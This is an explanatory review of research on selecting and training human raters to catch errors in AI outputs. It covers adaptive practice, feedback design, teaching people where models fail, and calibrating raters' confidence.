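Other studies test face matching directly. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, researchers used three online tests to find people with exceptional ability. They were about as accurate as professional facial examiners, and far more accurate than the examiners when both had only two seconds to study the faces. *Solving the Border Control Problem* cites a study in which trained specialists beat students on three tests, but beat untrained colleagues from their own organisation on only one. Some of the specialists' advantage may therefore come from motivation, or from who applies for such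 jobs. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* still describes both groups as highly accurate, and attributes the examiners' accuracy to extensive training and mentoring and the super-recognizers' to natural ability.

General ability may also stay useful longer than knowledge of particular cues, because a new generator can remove those cues. Chow and McGugin (2026), in *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces*, found that people who are good at recognising objects in general are better at telling real faces from AI-generated ones. These people also seem to depend less on specific cues.

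There is less evidence that people differ consistently in how well they catch errors by language models. In the study by Mizrak and colleagues, accuracy on the AI-advice problems correlated with reasoning (0.46) and control of attention (0.44), but had almost no relation to trust in AI (−0.01) or frequency of AI use (0.06). Hiring people because they are keen users of AI, or because they distrust it, would therefore help an employer very little.

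Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral questions alone and then with a chatbot. Among those whose solo ability they measured most precisely, solo ability correlated at 0.64 with the ability to work with AI. The best solo performers were often, but not always, the best with AI, which is another reason to test applicants with the tools they would use in the job. The ability to work with AI also seemed fairly general, since estimates of it from questions the AI could solve alone correlated at 0.80 with estimates from questions it couldn't. But these questions tested problem solving with a chatbot more than catching its errors, and no published study appears to have shown that the people who catch the most language-model errors still do so months later.

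Scores on Mizrak's test correlated at 0.41 with a separate measure of decision quality taken in the same session. If they predicted overseers' performance equally well, hiring the top-scoring fifth of applicants would raise average performance by about 0.57 standard deviations, so the average recruit would perform better than roughly 72% of applicants. Mizrak and colleagues advise further research before anyone uses the test for consequential decisions, partly because scores may not be comparable between occupations.

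This approach requires about five applicants for every job, which is unrealistic if the work calls for surgeons or specialists in maritime law. It also doesn't help existing staff, and even the best recruits will miss some types of error. Training can address those gaps, and the test results can show where each person should begin. A single test can't show how quickly someone will learn, so a company could test applicants again after a short course and consider their improvement, much as Sun and colleagues did with their crowd workers.

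## Choosing practice items and feedback, and what practice has achieved

Once it has a rater's test results, the program has to choose the error type, difficulty and order of the practice items, and how much to explain after each answer. Hardly anyone has compared these options in training for AI overseers, so most of the guidance comes from schools and from studies of online workers.

### Which error type comes next

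The obvious rule is to practise whatever the person is worst at. But that may be something practice barely improves, or something that almost never comes up at work. A better rule estimates how much harm one more practice item would prevent:

priority = (1 − mastery) × learning × share of errors at work × harm

The first two terms come from Bayesian knowledge tracing, and their product is the expected rise in mastery from one practice item. The share of errors comes from a random sample of the model's outputs. Managers have to choose the harm figure themselves, for example 1 for an ordinary error and 3 for one that does three times as much harm.

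| Error type | Mastery | Learning | Share of errors | Harm | Priority × 1,000 | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 0.30 | 0.10 | 20% | 1 | 14.0 | 43% |
| Faulty arithmetic | 0.80 | 0.10 | 40% | 1 | 8.0 | 25% |
| Misquoted court rulings | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10% | 3 | 7.5 | 23% |
| Mistakes in advanced chemistry | 0.10 | 0.01 | 30% | 1 | 2.7 | 8% |

This rater is worst at chemistry, but it comes last in the practice order because a few dozen items won't teach someone the subject. The company should send chemistry outputs to a chemist instead. Citations come first until the rater's mastery of them reaches 0.60, when their priority falls to 8.0, the same as arithmetic's.

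The program would use the rule like this:

1. It calculates the priority of each error type from the latest estimates.
2. It draws the next type at random, with odds in proportion to the priorities. If it always took the highest, the rater would soon know what to expect.
3. It decides at random, with equal odds, whether to show a flawed output or a sound look-alike.
4. It picks an item of that kind that the rater hasn't seen, at a suitable difficulty.
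5. It records the answer, gives feedback, updates the estimate of mastery and starts again.

The learning rates are the weak point because they have to come from earlier trainees' answers, which a new course doesn't have. Until it has them, the program can use the same rate for every type and leave out the types that clearly depend on specialist knowledge.

### How hard, and in what order

A practice item teaches little if everyone gets it right, and may also teach little if it is so hard that the rater can't follow the correction. Airport security has used adaptive computer training for years to deal with this. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, and as the screeners improve, the program makes the images harder by turning the weapon to an unusual angle, hiding it behind other objects or packing the bag more densely. Someone training AI raters could similarly place an error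 in a longer answer, surround it with correct statements of the same kind, or make a wrong figure more plausible.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to set difficulty, built for a Python programming course. The program chooses among four difficulty levels. It keeps a large set of guesses about the student, each specifying a starting performance, a ceiling and a speed of learning. After each problem, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit the student's latest work. It then simulates many possible sequences of upcoming problems and finds the one with the best predicted result. It uses only the first problem in that sequence, then plans again after the student answers.

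To judge whether a student has mastered a skill, the program uses a language model to estimate how many serious attempts the student needed and how good their questions to the course chatbot were. Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing relies on whether the first answer was right. Beginners' first attempts at code nearly always fail, often because of a typing slip, so that method would have estimated that no student had mastered any skill. A program for raters could use the sources they opened and their written reasons for flagging a passage.

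The order of practice items matters as well as their difficulty. In blocked practice, the rater judges items of one type together, for example ten citation items and then ten arithmetic items. This suits the first lesson on an error type, when the rater is still learning how to check for it. But the rater then knows in advance what to look for, and working that out is most of the task when nobody has pointed to an error. In mixed practice, the rater has to decide what to check, as on the job. A sensible compromise is to introduce each error type with a short block and use mixed practice after that.

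Mixed practice will feel harder, and scores during it will probably be lower. Psychologists call conditions that slow people down in practice but help them remember "desirable difficulties". Learners tend to undervalue these conditions and prefer whatever feels easy, according to research cited in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026). A company that lets raters choose their own practice, or judges the course by how much they enjoyed it, may therefore end up with a worse course.

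The program can use its estimate of raters' mastery, which falls during weeks without practice, to decide when to bring back an error type. If raters still catch nearly all errors of that type when it returns, they are forgetting more slowly than the program assumed, and the next gap can be longer.

### Examples that rule out a wrong rule

Raters often work with a rule of thumb, such as distrusting citations to journals they haven't heard of. The rule is right much of the time, so ordinary practice may never lead them to give it up. Researchers in *machine teaching*, a branch of computer science, look for examples that would lead a learner to abandon such a rule.

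Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, model a learner who holds one rule at a time. The learner keeps it as long as it gives the right answer. When it fails, the learner jumps to another rule at random, and is less likely to land on one that past examples have contradicted. The chance of holding a given rule is proportional to:

starting probability × a penalty for each example the rule got wrong

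The penalty is a multiplier below one half. It is smaller when the rule gave a wrong answer with high confidence, so a glaring error counts against the rule more than a borderline one. Earlier researchers had assumed that a single contradiction eliminates a rule for good, but Singla and colleagues found this assumption too brittle for real people.

Suppose a rater might hold one of three rules about citations, and each contradiction multiplies a rule's weight by 0.1.

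| Rule | Starting probability | Share of practice items it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to obscure journals are fake | 0.5 | 40% |
| Citations without a web link are fake | 0.3 | 30% |
| Citations that a search can't find are fake | 0.2 | 0% |

The rater's initial expected error rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 30%, or 29%. A fake citation from an obscure journal with no link would change nothing, because all three rules give the right answer. A genuine citation from an obscure journal with a link would contradict only the first rule. The best choice is a fake that names a famous journal and includes a link, since it contradicts both wrong rules. Their weights fall to 0.05 and 0.03, the correct rule's stays at 0.2, and the expected error rate drops to about 10%. A genuine citation from an obscure journal with no link then contradicts both wrong rules again and lowers the expected error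 rate to about 1%.

Real raters won't learn this fast, but the example shows why typical errors can make poor teaching material. The most useful items are fake citations that look credible and genuine ones that look suspicious.

Finding the shortest list of examples is computationally intractable in general, so STRICT, the algorithm proposed by Singla and colleagues, adds one example at a time, choosing whichever reduces the weighted error most. They prove that the resulting list isn't far from the shortest. They tested STRICT on simulated workers and on crowd workers who sorted pictures of invented insects, of butterflies and moths, and of woodpeckers, and they report that the teaching was effective.

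STRICT has two limitations when used with AI errors. It assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner might think of. A rater who has never considered searching for a citation won't get that idea from being wrong about journals, so someone has to explain the check first. STRICT also fixes its list in advance, regardless of the person's answers. To make it adaptive, a program would have to estimate which rule each rater holds, perhaps from the pattern of their mistakes in the baseline test.

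In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) later applied a similar idea to teaching people when to trust an AI. They assume that people decide by recalling similar cases. Their program picks each example, and the range of similar cases it should stand for, to reduce the person's expected errors the most. In simulations with 30 examples, learners came within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible accuracy if the program knew which questions they would get wrong by themselves. If it didn't know, the gap was 13.5 points, compared with 16.7 points for learners who got no teaching. Whether the program knew how much learners already relied on the AI made hardly any difference. These results give some support for testing people before choosing their examples, although real people may not follow the assumptions built into the simulated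 learners.

### Verdict, location or reason

Feedback can give only the verdict, add where the flaw is, or also explain why it is a flaw. The verdict alone teaches little when an output is long, because a rater who passed a twenty-sentence answer and learns only that it was flawed may suspect the wrong sentence. Showing the location takes almost no extra work, since the error bank already records it.

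Explanations may add less than one would expect. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who couldn't yet write an equation for the fence around a field. Everyone tried three practice problems, with one of four kinds of feedback after each:

- the correct equation;
- the correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram;
- the same, plus a few sentences from a language model about the person's own mistake;
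- a conversation in which a language model asked guiding questions until the person found the answer or ran out of turns.

On harder versions of the practised problems, neither kind of explanation reliably beat seeing only the correct equation, and the personal explanations were no better than the general ones. People nevertheless thought the explanations helped them more. Those who were given the guiding questions corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation and scored 0.24 standard deviations (SD) higher than those who read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took them 13 minutes instead of 7.

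The gain only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it didn't extend to problems that required other skills. The extra time is a bigger concern, because the other groups could have spent those six minutes on more practice problems, and the experiment didn't test whether that would have worked as well. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions wouldn't be worth the time, so they weren't looking for this result.

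For a rater who has missed an invented citation, the equivalent would be a second attempt with hints. The program might first say that one of the sources needs checking, then point to the paragraph, and reveal the citation only if the rater still can't find it. Asher and colleagues gave their language model the correct answer and a written explanation beforehand. A training program should likewise give its tutor the entry from the error bank, or the tutor may add errors of its own. Feedback on sound outputs needs equal care, because a rater who wrongly flagged a genuine citation needs to know how they could have confirmed it.

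### Teaching people where a model fails

Several experiments have taught people a model's weak spots so that they know when to doubt it. In the 2022 study by Mozannar and colleagues, crowd workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI answer for them. The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know its weaknesses exactly, making it always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

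Fifty workers went through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples and some typical words from the topic, and wrote down a lesson in their own words. They then answered 15 questions with their lessons on screen. Another 50 workers had no teaching. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely the wording of an answer matched the correct one. The taught group scored 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6.

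That comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Half of the taught workers wrote accurate lessons, such as that the AI was bad at a particular topic, and they scored 62.8. The other half wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant, and scored 53.5. The lessons needn't have caused the gap, since better readers may have both written better lessons and scored higher. But a course can easily check whether trainees have drawn the right conclusion from an example, and if half of them haven't, it should give them that conclusion.

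Mozannar and colleagues' next system, IntegrAI, looks for situations in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. In its 2023 trial, each lesson had three steps. The person judged an example with the AI's help, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the wider situation, with advice on whether to trust the AI in it and a gallery of similar cases. Afterwards, the program repeated every lesson whose example the person had got wrong, which was the only part of the training that adapted to the individual.

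They tried it on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights in blurred photos | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, advice shown during the test instead of lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

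The lessons raised people's accuracy with the AI on traffic lights by 5.4 points, making them more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. They also decided faster. The lessons had no effect on exam questions, and Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people knew too little about the subjects and that the AI's explanations were too convincing. Someone who knows that a chatbot is bad at a subject still can't give the right answer if they don't know it themselves.

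Another group in the traffic-light task got only the verdicts, on situations picked by a different method, and reached 80.4%. This wasn't significantly better than no lessons, so the researchers conclude that familiarity with the task doesn't explain why the full lessons worked. That inference is shaky because the verdicts alone may have worked as well as the full lessons, which scored 2.2 points higher with a standard error of about 1.9.

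Stringham and colleagues thought the exam-question trial had measured the wrong thing. They reused its questions and its descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. Twenty people judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions, and judged the same 20 again. Eighteen people improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 SD).

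This measure is closer to a rater's job, since a rater can usefully flag an answer without knowing the right one. But the study had no comparison group, and people may judge questions better the second time just because they have already thought about them. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but in the last pilot they trusted only two of the six workers to have understood the task.

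The average also hides some large losses. Accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, and from 60% to 92% for elementary maths, but it fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Each figure depends on very few questions, because only 20 were spread over many subjects, but falls of this size are a warning. A course that teaches "the model is weak at X" also has to show people which questions fall outside X, and the program should keep tracking how well raters do on the error types they were already good at.

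These three studies trained people to recognize when to suspect the AI, which helps a rater decide where to spend time. None of them had people look for a flaw in a finished answer, which is a separate skill.

### Practising on whole outputs

Fan and Chang ran the largest experiment on finding specific errors, at a Chinese university. They randomly assigned 744 undergraduates to four ways of writing reports, and 639 completed the study. Over four weeks, each student wrote four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words for a graded course. Everyone then took the same test, without AI, in which they had to find 12 errors planted in a 1,200-word AI-written report. A catch counted only if the student correctly explained what was wrong.

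| What the student did each week | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| Evaluated and revised a complete draft written by AI | 61% |
| Wrote a draft, got feedback from AI and revised it | 53% |
| Wrote a draft, let AI revise it, and accepted or rejected each change | 51% |
| Did everything without AI | 51% |

The students who evaluated whole drafts caught about one more error out of every twelve than the other students. The analysis adjusted for false alarms, so the advantage didn't come just from marking more passages. It appeared for invented or misused citations, faulty logic and conclusions the data didn't support, but there were four errors of each type, so the separate results are only suggestive.

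Judging single edits didn't help, even though those students also spent four weeks judging an AI's work. The AI had already chosen which passages to change, so the students never had to search for a problem. The result fits the distinction between recognising an error and looking for one, and it counts against practice in which the program highlights a passage and the trainee judges whether it is wrong. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

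Nobody tested how well the students caught errors before the course, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups started out very different. The final test came straight after the last report, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts. The students who evaluated drafts could ask the AI for help, and on average 28% of their requests asked it to make the judgement for them. Students who said they tended to let AI think for them made such requests more often. A practice program for raters should therefore make them commit to a verdict before they can ask an assistant for help.

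These students improved without any reported feedback on planted errors, but it is doubtful that practice without feedback usually works. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people who labelled manipulative techniques in invented conversations. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. The second time, they were faster (5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6) and more confident in their answers. But agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and chance could explain the difference. Agreement rose slightly only among the psychologists and communication experts.

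There was no answer key, so the study can't show whether anyone became more accurate. A language model given 30 of the later labels as examples did slightly better at labelling other conversations than one given the earlier labels, scoring 0.536 compared with 0.521. But it was predicting labels from the same 25 people, who may only have become more consistent. The annotators also had a training session at the start and another session to clear up questions after the first 30 texts, so they weren't learning from labelling alone. On this evidence, experience makes people quicker and more confident, but not necessarily more accurate.

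Just encountering errors doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had already filled in. Some saw three wrong labels at the start, which might have made them more careful, but this had little or no effect on their later corrections. Offering a bonus to the best performers didn't help. People who liked AI less were more accurate, because they left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected. In the Turkish study of employees, though, trust in AI had almost no relation to catching its errors, so it would be premature to train people to dislike AI.

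Monitors show a similar pattern. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people tasks to complete with an AI agent, some of which contained an easy-to-miss defect. They resolved 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The researchers shuffled the tasks between rounds, so easier tasks don't explain the rise, but familiarity with the set-up might. With so few defects, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 46 percentage points. People who said they often used AI agents did no better than the rest, which again suggests that experience alone teaches people little.

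Practice with feedback has looked more effective, at least on pictures, as with the crowd workers Sun and colleagues studied and the people Kondapaneni and colleagues taught to sort retinal scans. But neither study had a comparison group without feedback. The Vietnamese radiologists' gain on spiky masses may also have come partly from flagging more readily.

### What adaptivity adds

All the gains so far came from practice that was the same, or nearly the same, for everyone. An adaptive program has to beat a good fixed course, and very few trials make that comparison. Chung and colleagues looked for earlier trials and found that most had changed several things at once or compared the adaptive version with a weak alternative.

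Their own trial is much cleaner. It ran for five months in ten high schools in Taipei, and all the students had the same Python lessons and AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to practice problems whose difficulty the program chose, and the other half to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, leaving out students who dropped out or were suspected of cheating, among others. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups. On a written exam without AI, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher.

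An effect of 0.15 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. It required no extra teaching time, so it is well worth having for a school system, but it is small for an employer. If raters' hit rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the same effect would raise them by about 2 points. A simple trial would need around 700 raters in each group to detect it reliably, and few companies have that many.

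The result may also not carry over directly to raters. The program adapted only the difficulty, and every student worked through the same topics in the same order. Choosing the error types for each rater could add to the benefit, especially if raters differ widely in which errors they miss. But Chung and colleagues think the adaptive group did better mainly because the students stayed more engaged. That benefit may be smaller for raters whose employer pays them to finish a course.

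Tutoring in general seems to have modest effects. Asher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which human tutoring raised results by 0.32 SD. In a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools, Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, raised results by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about the same as the charity's ordinary practice exercises. Students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Raters would probably also seldom ask for help, so feedback should appear after every miss.

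Many newer AI tutors have never been tested this way. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on tutoring with language models. Only nine described a system that estimated what the learner knew, used the estimate to choose what to do next, and measured some result. Ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

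No one seems to have run even a first trial of adaptive training with AI raters. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Rheault and colleagues (2026) survey AI for investigators who work from public sources. They describe human oversight as the part of responsible AI that people propose most and evaluate least, and they call for structured training with measurable results, developed alongside the systems that people will oversee.

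A company whose raters get no feedback should probably start by providing it, using a fixed set of whole outputs with plenty of look-alikes and showing raters where every flaw is. The first adaptive feature to add would be the simplest, letting raters skip what they can already do. Suppose a course has 200 items split evenly among ten error types, and a rater has already mastered six of the types. At three minutes an item, keeping two items per mastered type as a check and skipping the other 108 would save more than five hours, even if the rater's final score were the same as after the full course.

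## Training people to judge their own confidence

Overseers often have to give both a verdict and how confident they are in it. Organisations use that confidence to decide whose vote counts for more, which cases go to a specialist and which outputs need a second check. If a monitor feels 99% sure that an agent's command is harmless, nobody is likely to check it again. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for stated confidence, since Shi and colleagues found it only weakly related to whether the raters were right.

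Raters' stated confidence can also affect the AI, because developers can train a model on "70% likely to be flawed" as well as on a plain yes or no. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which well-calibrated probabilities from annotators made the models trained on them more accurate.

Psychologists were training people to judge their own confidence long before people began rating chatbots. The trials described here used trivia, world events and simple images, and none had people look for errors in a language model's answers.

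### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if, of all the verdicts they give with 80% confidence, 80% prove right, and likewise at every other level. The Brier score measures how far stated confidence is from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a rater's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose a rater gets seven of ten verdicts right. If they state 90% confidence each time, each right verdict scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If they state 70% each time, the average improves to 0.21. But in both cases the rater states the same confidence for every verdict, so a manager couldn't use it to tell which three are wrong.

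For that, the rater has to be more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers call this *discrimination* or *resolution*. (It is unrelated to the discrimination of a test item.) The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + p × (1 − p)

Here p is the overall share of verdicts that are right. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated confidence level and the share of verdicts at that level that are right. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and p.

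| Confidence stated on ten verdicts, seven of them right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% on four (all right), 50% on six (three right) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A colleague with time to recheck six of the ten verdicts should choose the six that the last rater marked 50%, because they include all three errors. Six verdicts picked at random from either of the other raters would include fewer than two errors on average.

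An organisation can also fix poor calibration without training anyone. If past results show that a rater is right only 70% of the time when they state 90% confidence, a program can replace their 90% with 70%. But if a rater states 90% for every verdict, no formula can use those numbers to separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

### Practising with a calibration curve

The usual training procedure is simple.

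1. The rater gives a verdict and states how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%.
2. The program reveals the correct verdict.
3. After a batch, the program groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. This is the calibration curve, and a perfectly calibrated person's curve is a straight diagonal line.
4. The rater sees where they were too sure or not sure enough, adjusts, and starts another batch.

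*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel) describes a commercial course that adds two techniques for choosing a confidence level. In the *equivalent bet*, someone who has said 80% imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If they would rather spin the wheel, they are less than 80% sure. In a *premortem*, they assume that their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

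The premortem addresses people's tendency to look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it, a cause of overconfidence that *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) investigated. Recchia's freelancers, who grew surer of wrong answers as they researched them, may have been doing this.

Feedback on people's calibration seems to help more than correcting their individual answers, though it doesn't always work. Hegeman and colleagues conclude from earlier research that revealing the right answer after each question doesn't improve calibration, but Kelly and Mandel cite some studies in which it did. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that calibration feedback helped people who made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Sieck and Arkes found that,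 on a task in which people guessed jurors' opinions, calibration feedback helped only in an enhanced form.

Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more answers, according to Hegeman and colleagues. The table shows 200 answers from an invented rater.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 30 | 17 | 57% | ±18 points |
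| 60–69% | 30 | 19 | 63% | ±17 points |
| 70–79% | 40 | 26 | 65% | ±15 points |
| 80–89% | 40 | 28 | 70% | ±14 points |
| 90–100% | 60 | 47 | 78% | ±10 points |

This rater is clearly overconfident when stating 90% or more, but the other groups are too small to support firm conclusions. With 100 answers, the margins would be about 1.4 times as wide. Separate curves for ten error types would take at least 1,000 answers, so most programs will have to use one curve per person, or perhaps one for "flawed" verdicts and one for "sound" ones.

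### What confidence training has achieved

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with comprehensive feedback after every session. Participants' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total, but if the pattern holds for raters, answering one long batch of questions and then seeing their calibration curve would provide most of the benefit, and some raters would not need the training.

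The largest trial comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years, on questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The training warned against overconfidence and included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

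| | Average confidence | Forecasts right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect didn't fade over the forecasting year. The similar drop within teams wasn't statistically significant. About two thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better forecasts. Experience alone again did little, since forecasters who took part for two or three years were no better calibrated than newcomers.

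*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the project's training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. The training covered more than confidence, and trained forecasters did best when they based a forecast on how often similar events had happened before. A rater could similarly ask how often the model gets that kind of question wrong. But the volunteers were unusually well educated and started out only slightly overconfident, so the results may not hold for typical raters.

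### Whether it carries over to other subjects

Ideally, a rater who learns to judge their confidence about citations would also judge it better about arithmetic, but the evidence that training carries over in this way is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved modestly on several related tasks but not at all on two others. In *Enhancing Calibration*, Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein found that a practice test improved calibration on a later test only when both drew on closely related knowledge and ways of thinking.

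One company's course shows that a single task can be misleading. The online essay *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a webinar by Hubbard Decision Research in which two newcomers were grossly overconfident at first and perfectly calibrated by the final set of questions. Kelly and Mandel tested the company's three-to-four-hour online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people. They also gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

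The analysts' ranges were far too narrow at first, but much better calibrated after the course. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely than others to improve on the other. There was no comparison group, but Kelly and Mandel argue convincingly that the course mostly taught people to express less confidence. It spent far more time on the dangers of overconfidence than on the dangers of underconfidence. If they are right, the course would have made a perfectly calibrated person less accurate in judging their own confidence.

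A program for raters can avoid this by first finding out whether each person is overconfident or underconfident, then telling the underconfident raters to trust themselves more. This is a simple form of adaptive training, which a standard course can't provide.

The strongest claim that this training transfers to other tasks comes from Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. In each of eight sessions, 61 people judged 270 times which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After every 27 judgements, one group earned points for calibration, measured by a version of the Brier score, and the other for coping with fainter images. The calibration group became better calibrated on both the brightness task and a memory task they hadn't trained on.

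Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed two problems: the test before training offered no points, and the rating scale changed its meaning afterwards. In the first session, a rating of 1 meant "very low confidence", which most people would take to mean a guess. The training then scored a 1 as certainty of being wrong, so people had good reason to give higher ratings. Their confidence jumped within the first few judgements of the second session, and the rest of the training didn't clearly improve how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

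Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with a consistent scale and points from the start, and found moderate evidence that it did not improve this ability. They tested only 18 people and compared them with Carpenter's original control group, so the result isn't conclusive, but it removes much of the reason for optimism. A training program should also define its confidence scale in percentages and never change it, because a change in how people use the scale may look like an improvement in skill.

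Other research suggests that some transfer may be possible. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* concludes that people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is partly general and partly specific to each subject. A company could test for transfer with little extra work by leaving an error type out of the confidence feedback and plotting a separate curve for it.

### Learning caution from an AI

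Hegeman and colleagues tried a method that needs no instructor and no calibration curve. They recruited 300 Americans online to judge whether white blood cells in images were *blasts*, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants stated a probability from 0% to 100%, so "10% blast" meant 90% confidence that the cell was not one. After seeing 40 examples, they went through three phases:

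- 100 images, with the correct answer after each;
- 100 images, with an AI's prediction after each instead of the correct answer;
- 180 images with neither, and a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

The AI was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of 100, which saw the same predictions in different forms. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious because its developers had trained it on people's averaged judgements. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched the AI's accuracy and were therefore close to 0% or 100% for most images. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

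Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups barely changed. Accuracy rose in all three groups by about 3 or 4 percentage points from around 70%, with no clear difference between them.

At the start, nearly half of all answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, far more certainty than beginners could justify. Hegeman and colleagues estimate that when a typical participant in the cautious group was 90% sure, they were right about 65% of the time before seeing the AI and about 77% afterwards. These participants improved by reserving high confidence for fewer answers. The corrected AI's high confidence was justified, so it gave overconfident people no example of caution to follow.

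The participants did not learn which cells called for caution. When the researchers mathematically removed any general shift in each person's confidence, the groups that had seen probabilities had improved no more than the group that had seen only categories. People had adopted the AI's overall level of certainty and applied it to everything, much as Kelly and Mandel's analysts seem to have done after their course.

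A one-line instruction to be less sure might have worked as well, since no group received one. The test also came straight after the training, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. A cautious AI could harm raters who are already underconfident. Hegeman and colleagues suggest adjusting the AI's displayed certainty to each learner, but add that the adjustment should be explicit and the AI's true probabilities should remain available.

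The result matters even to companies that never plan to train anyone this way, because it suggests that people who work with an AI assistant adopt its level of confidence and keep it when the assistant is gone. Raters who use a highly accurate and confident assistant may stay just as confident about the outputs they judge alone.

### When confidence training is worth the time

Suppose a rater gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, and a specialist who never errs can recheck 30 of them. If the rater is equally confident in every verdict, the specialist must choose at random and finds nine of the 30 errors on average, so 21 get through. Now suppose the rater is sure of 60 verdicts, of which ten are wrong, and unsure of 40, of which 20 are wrong. Rechecking 30 of the unsure verdicts finds 15 errors on average, so only 15 get through. With random rechecks, practice at detecting errors would have to raise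 the rater's accuracy from 70% to about 79% to achieve the same result.

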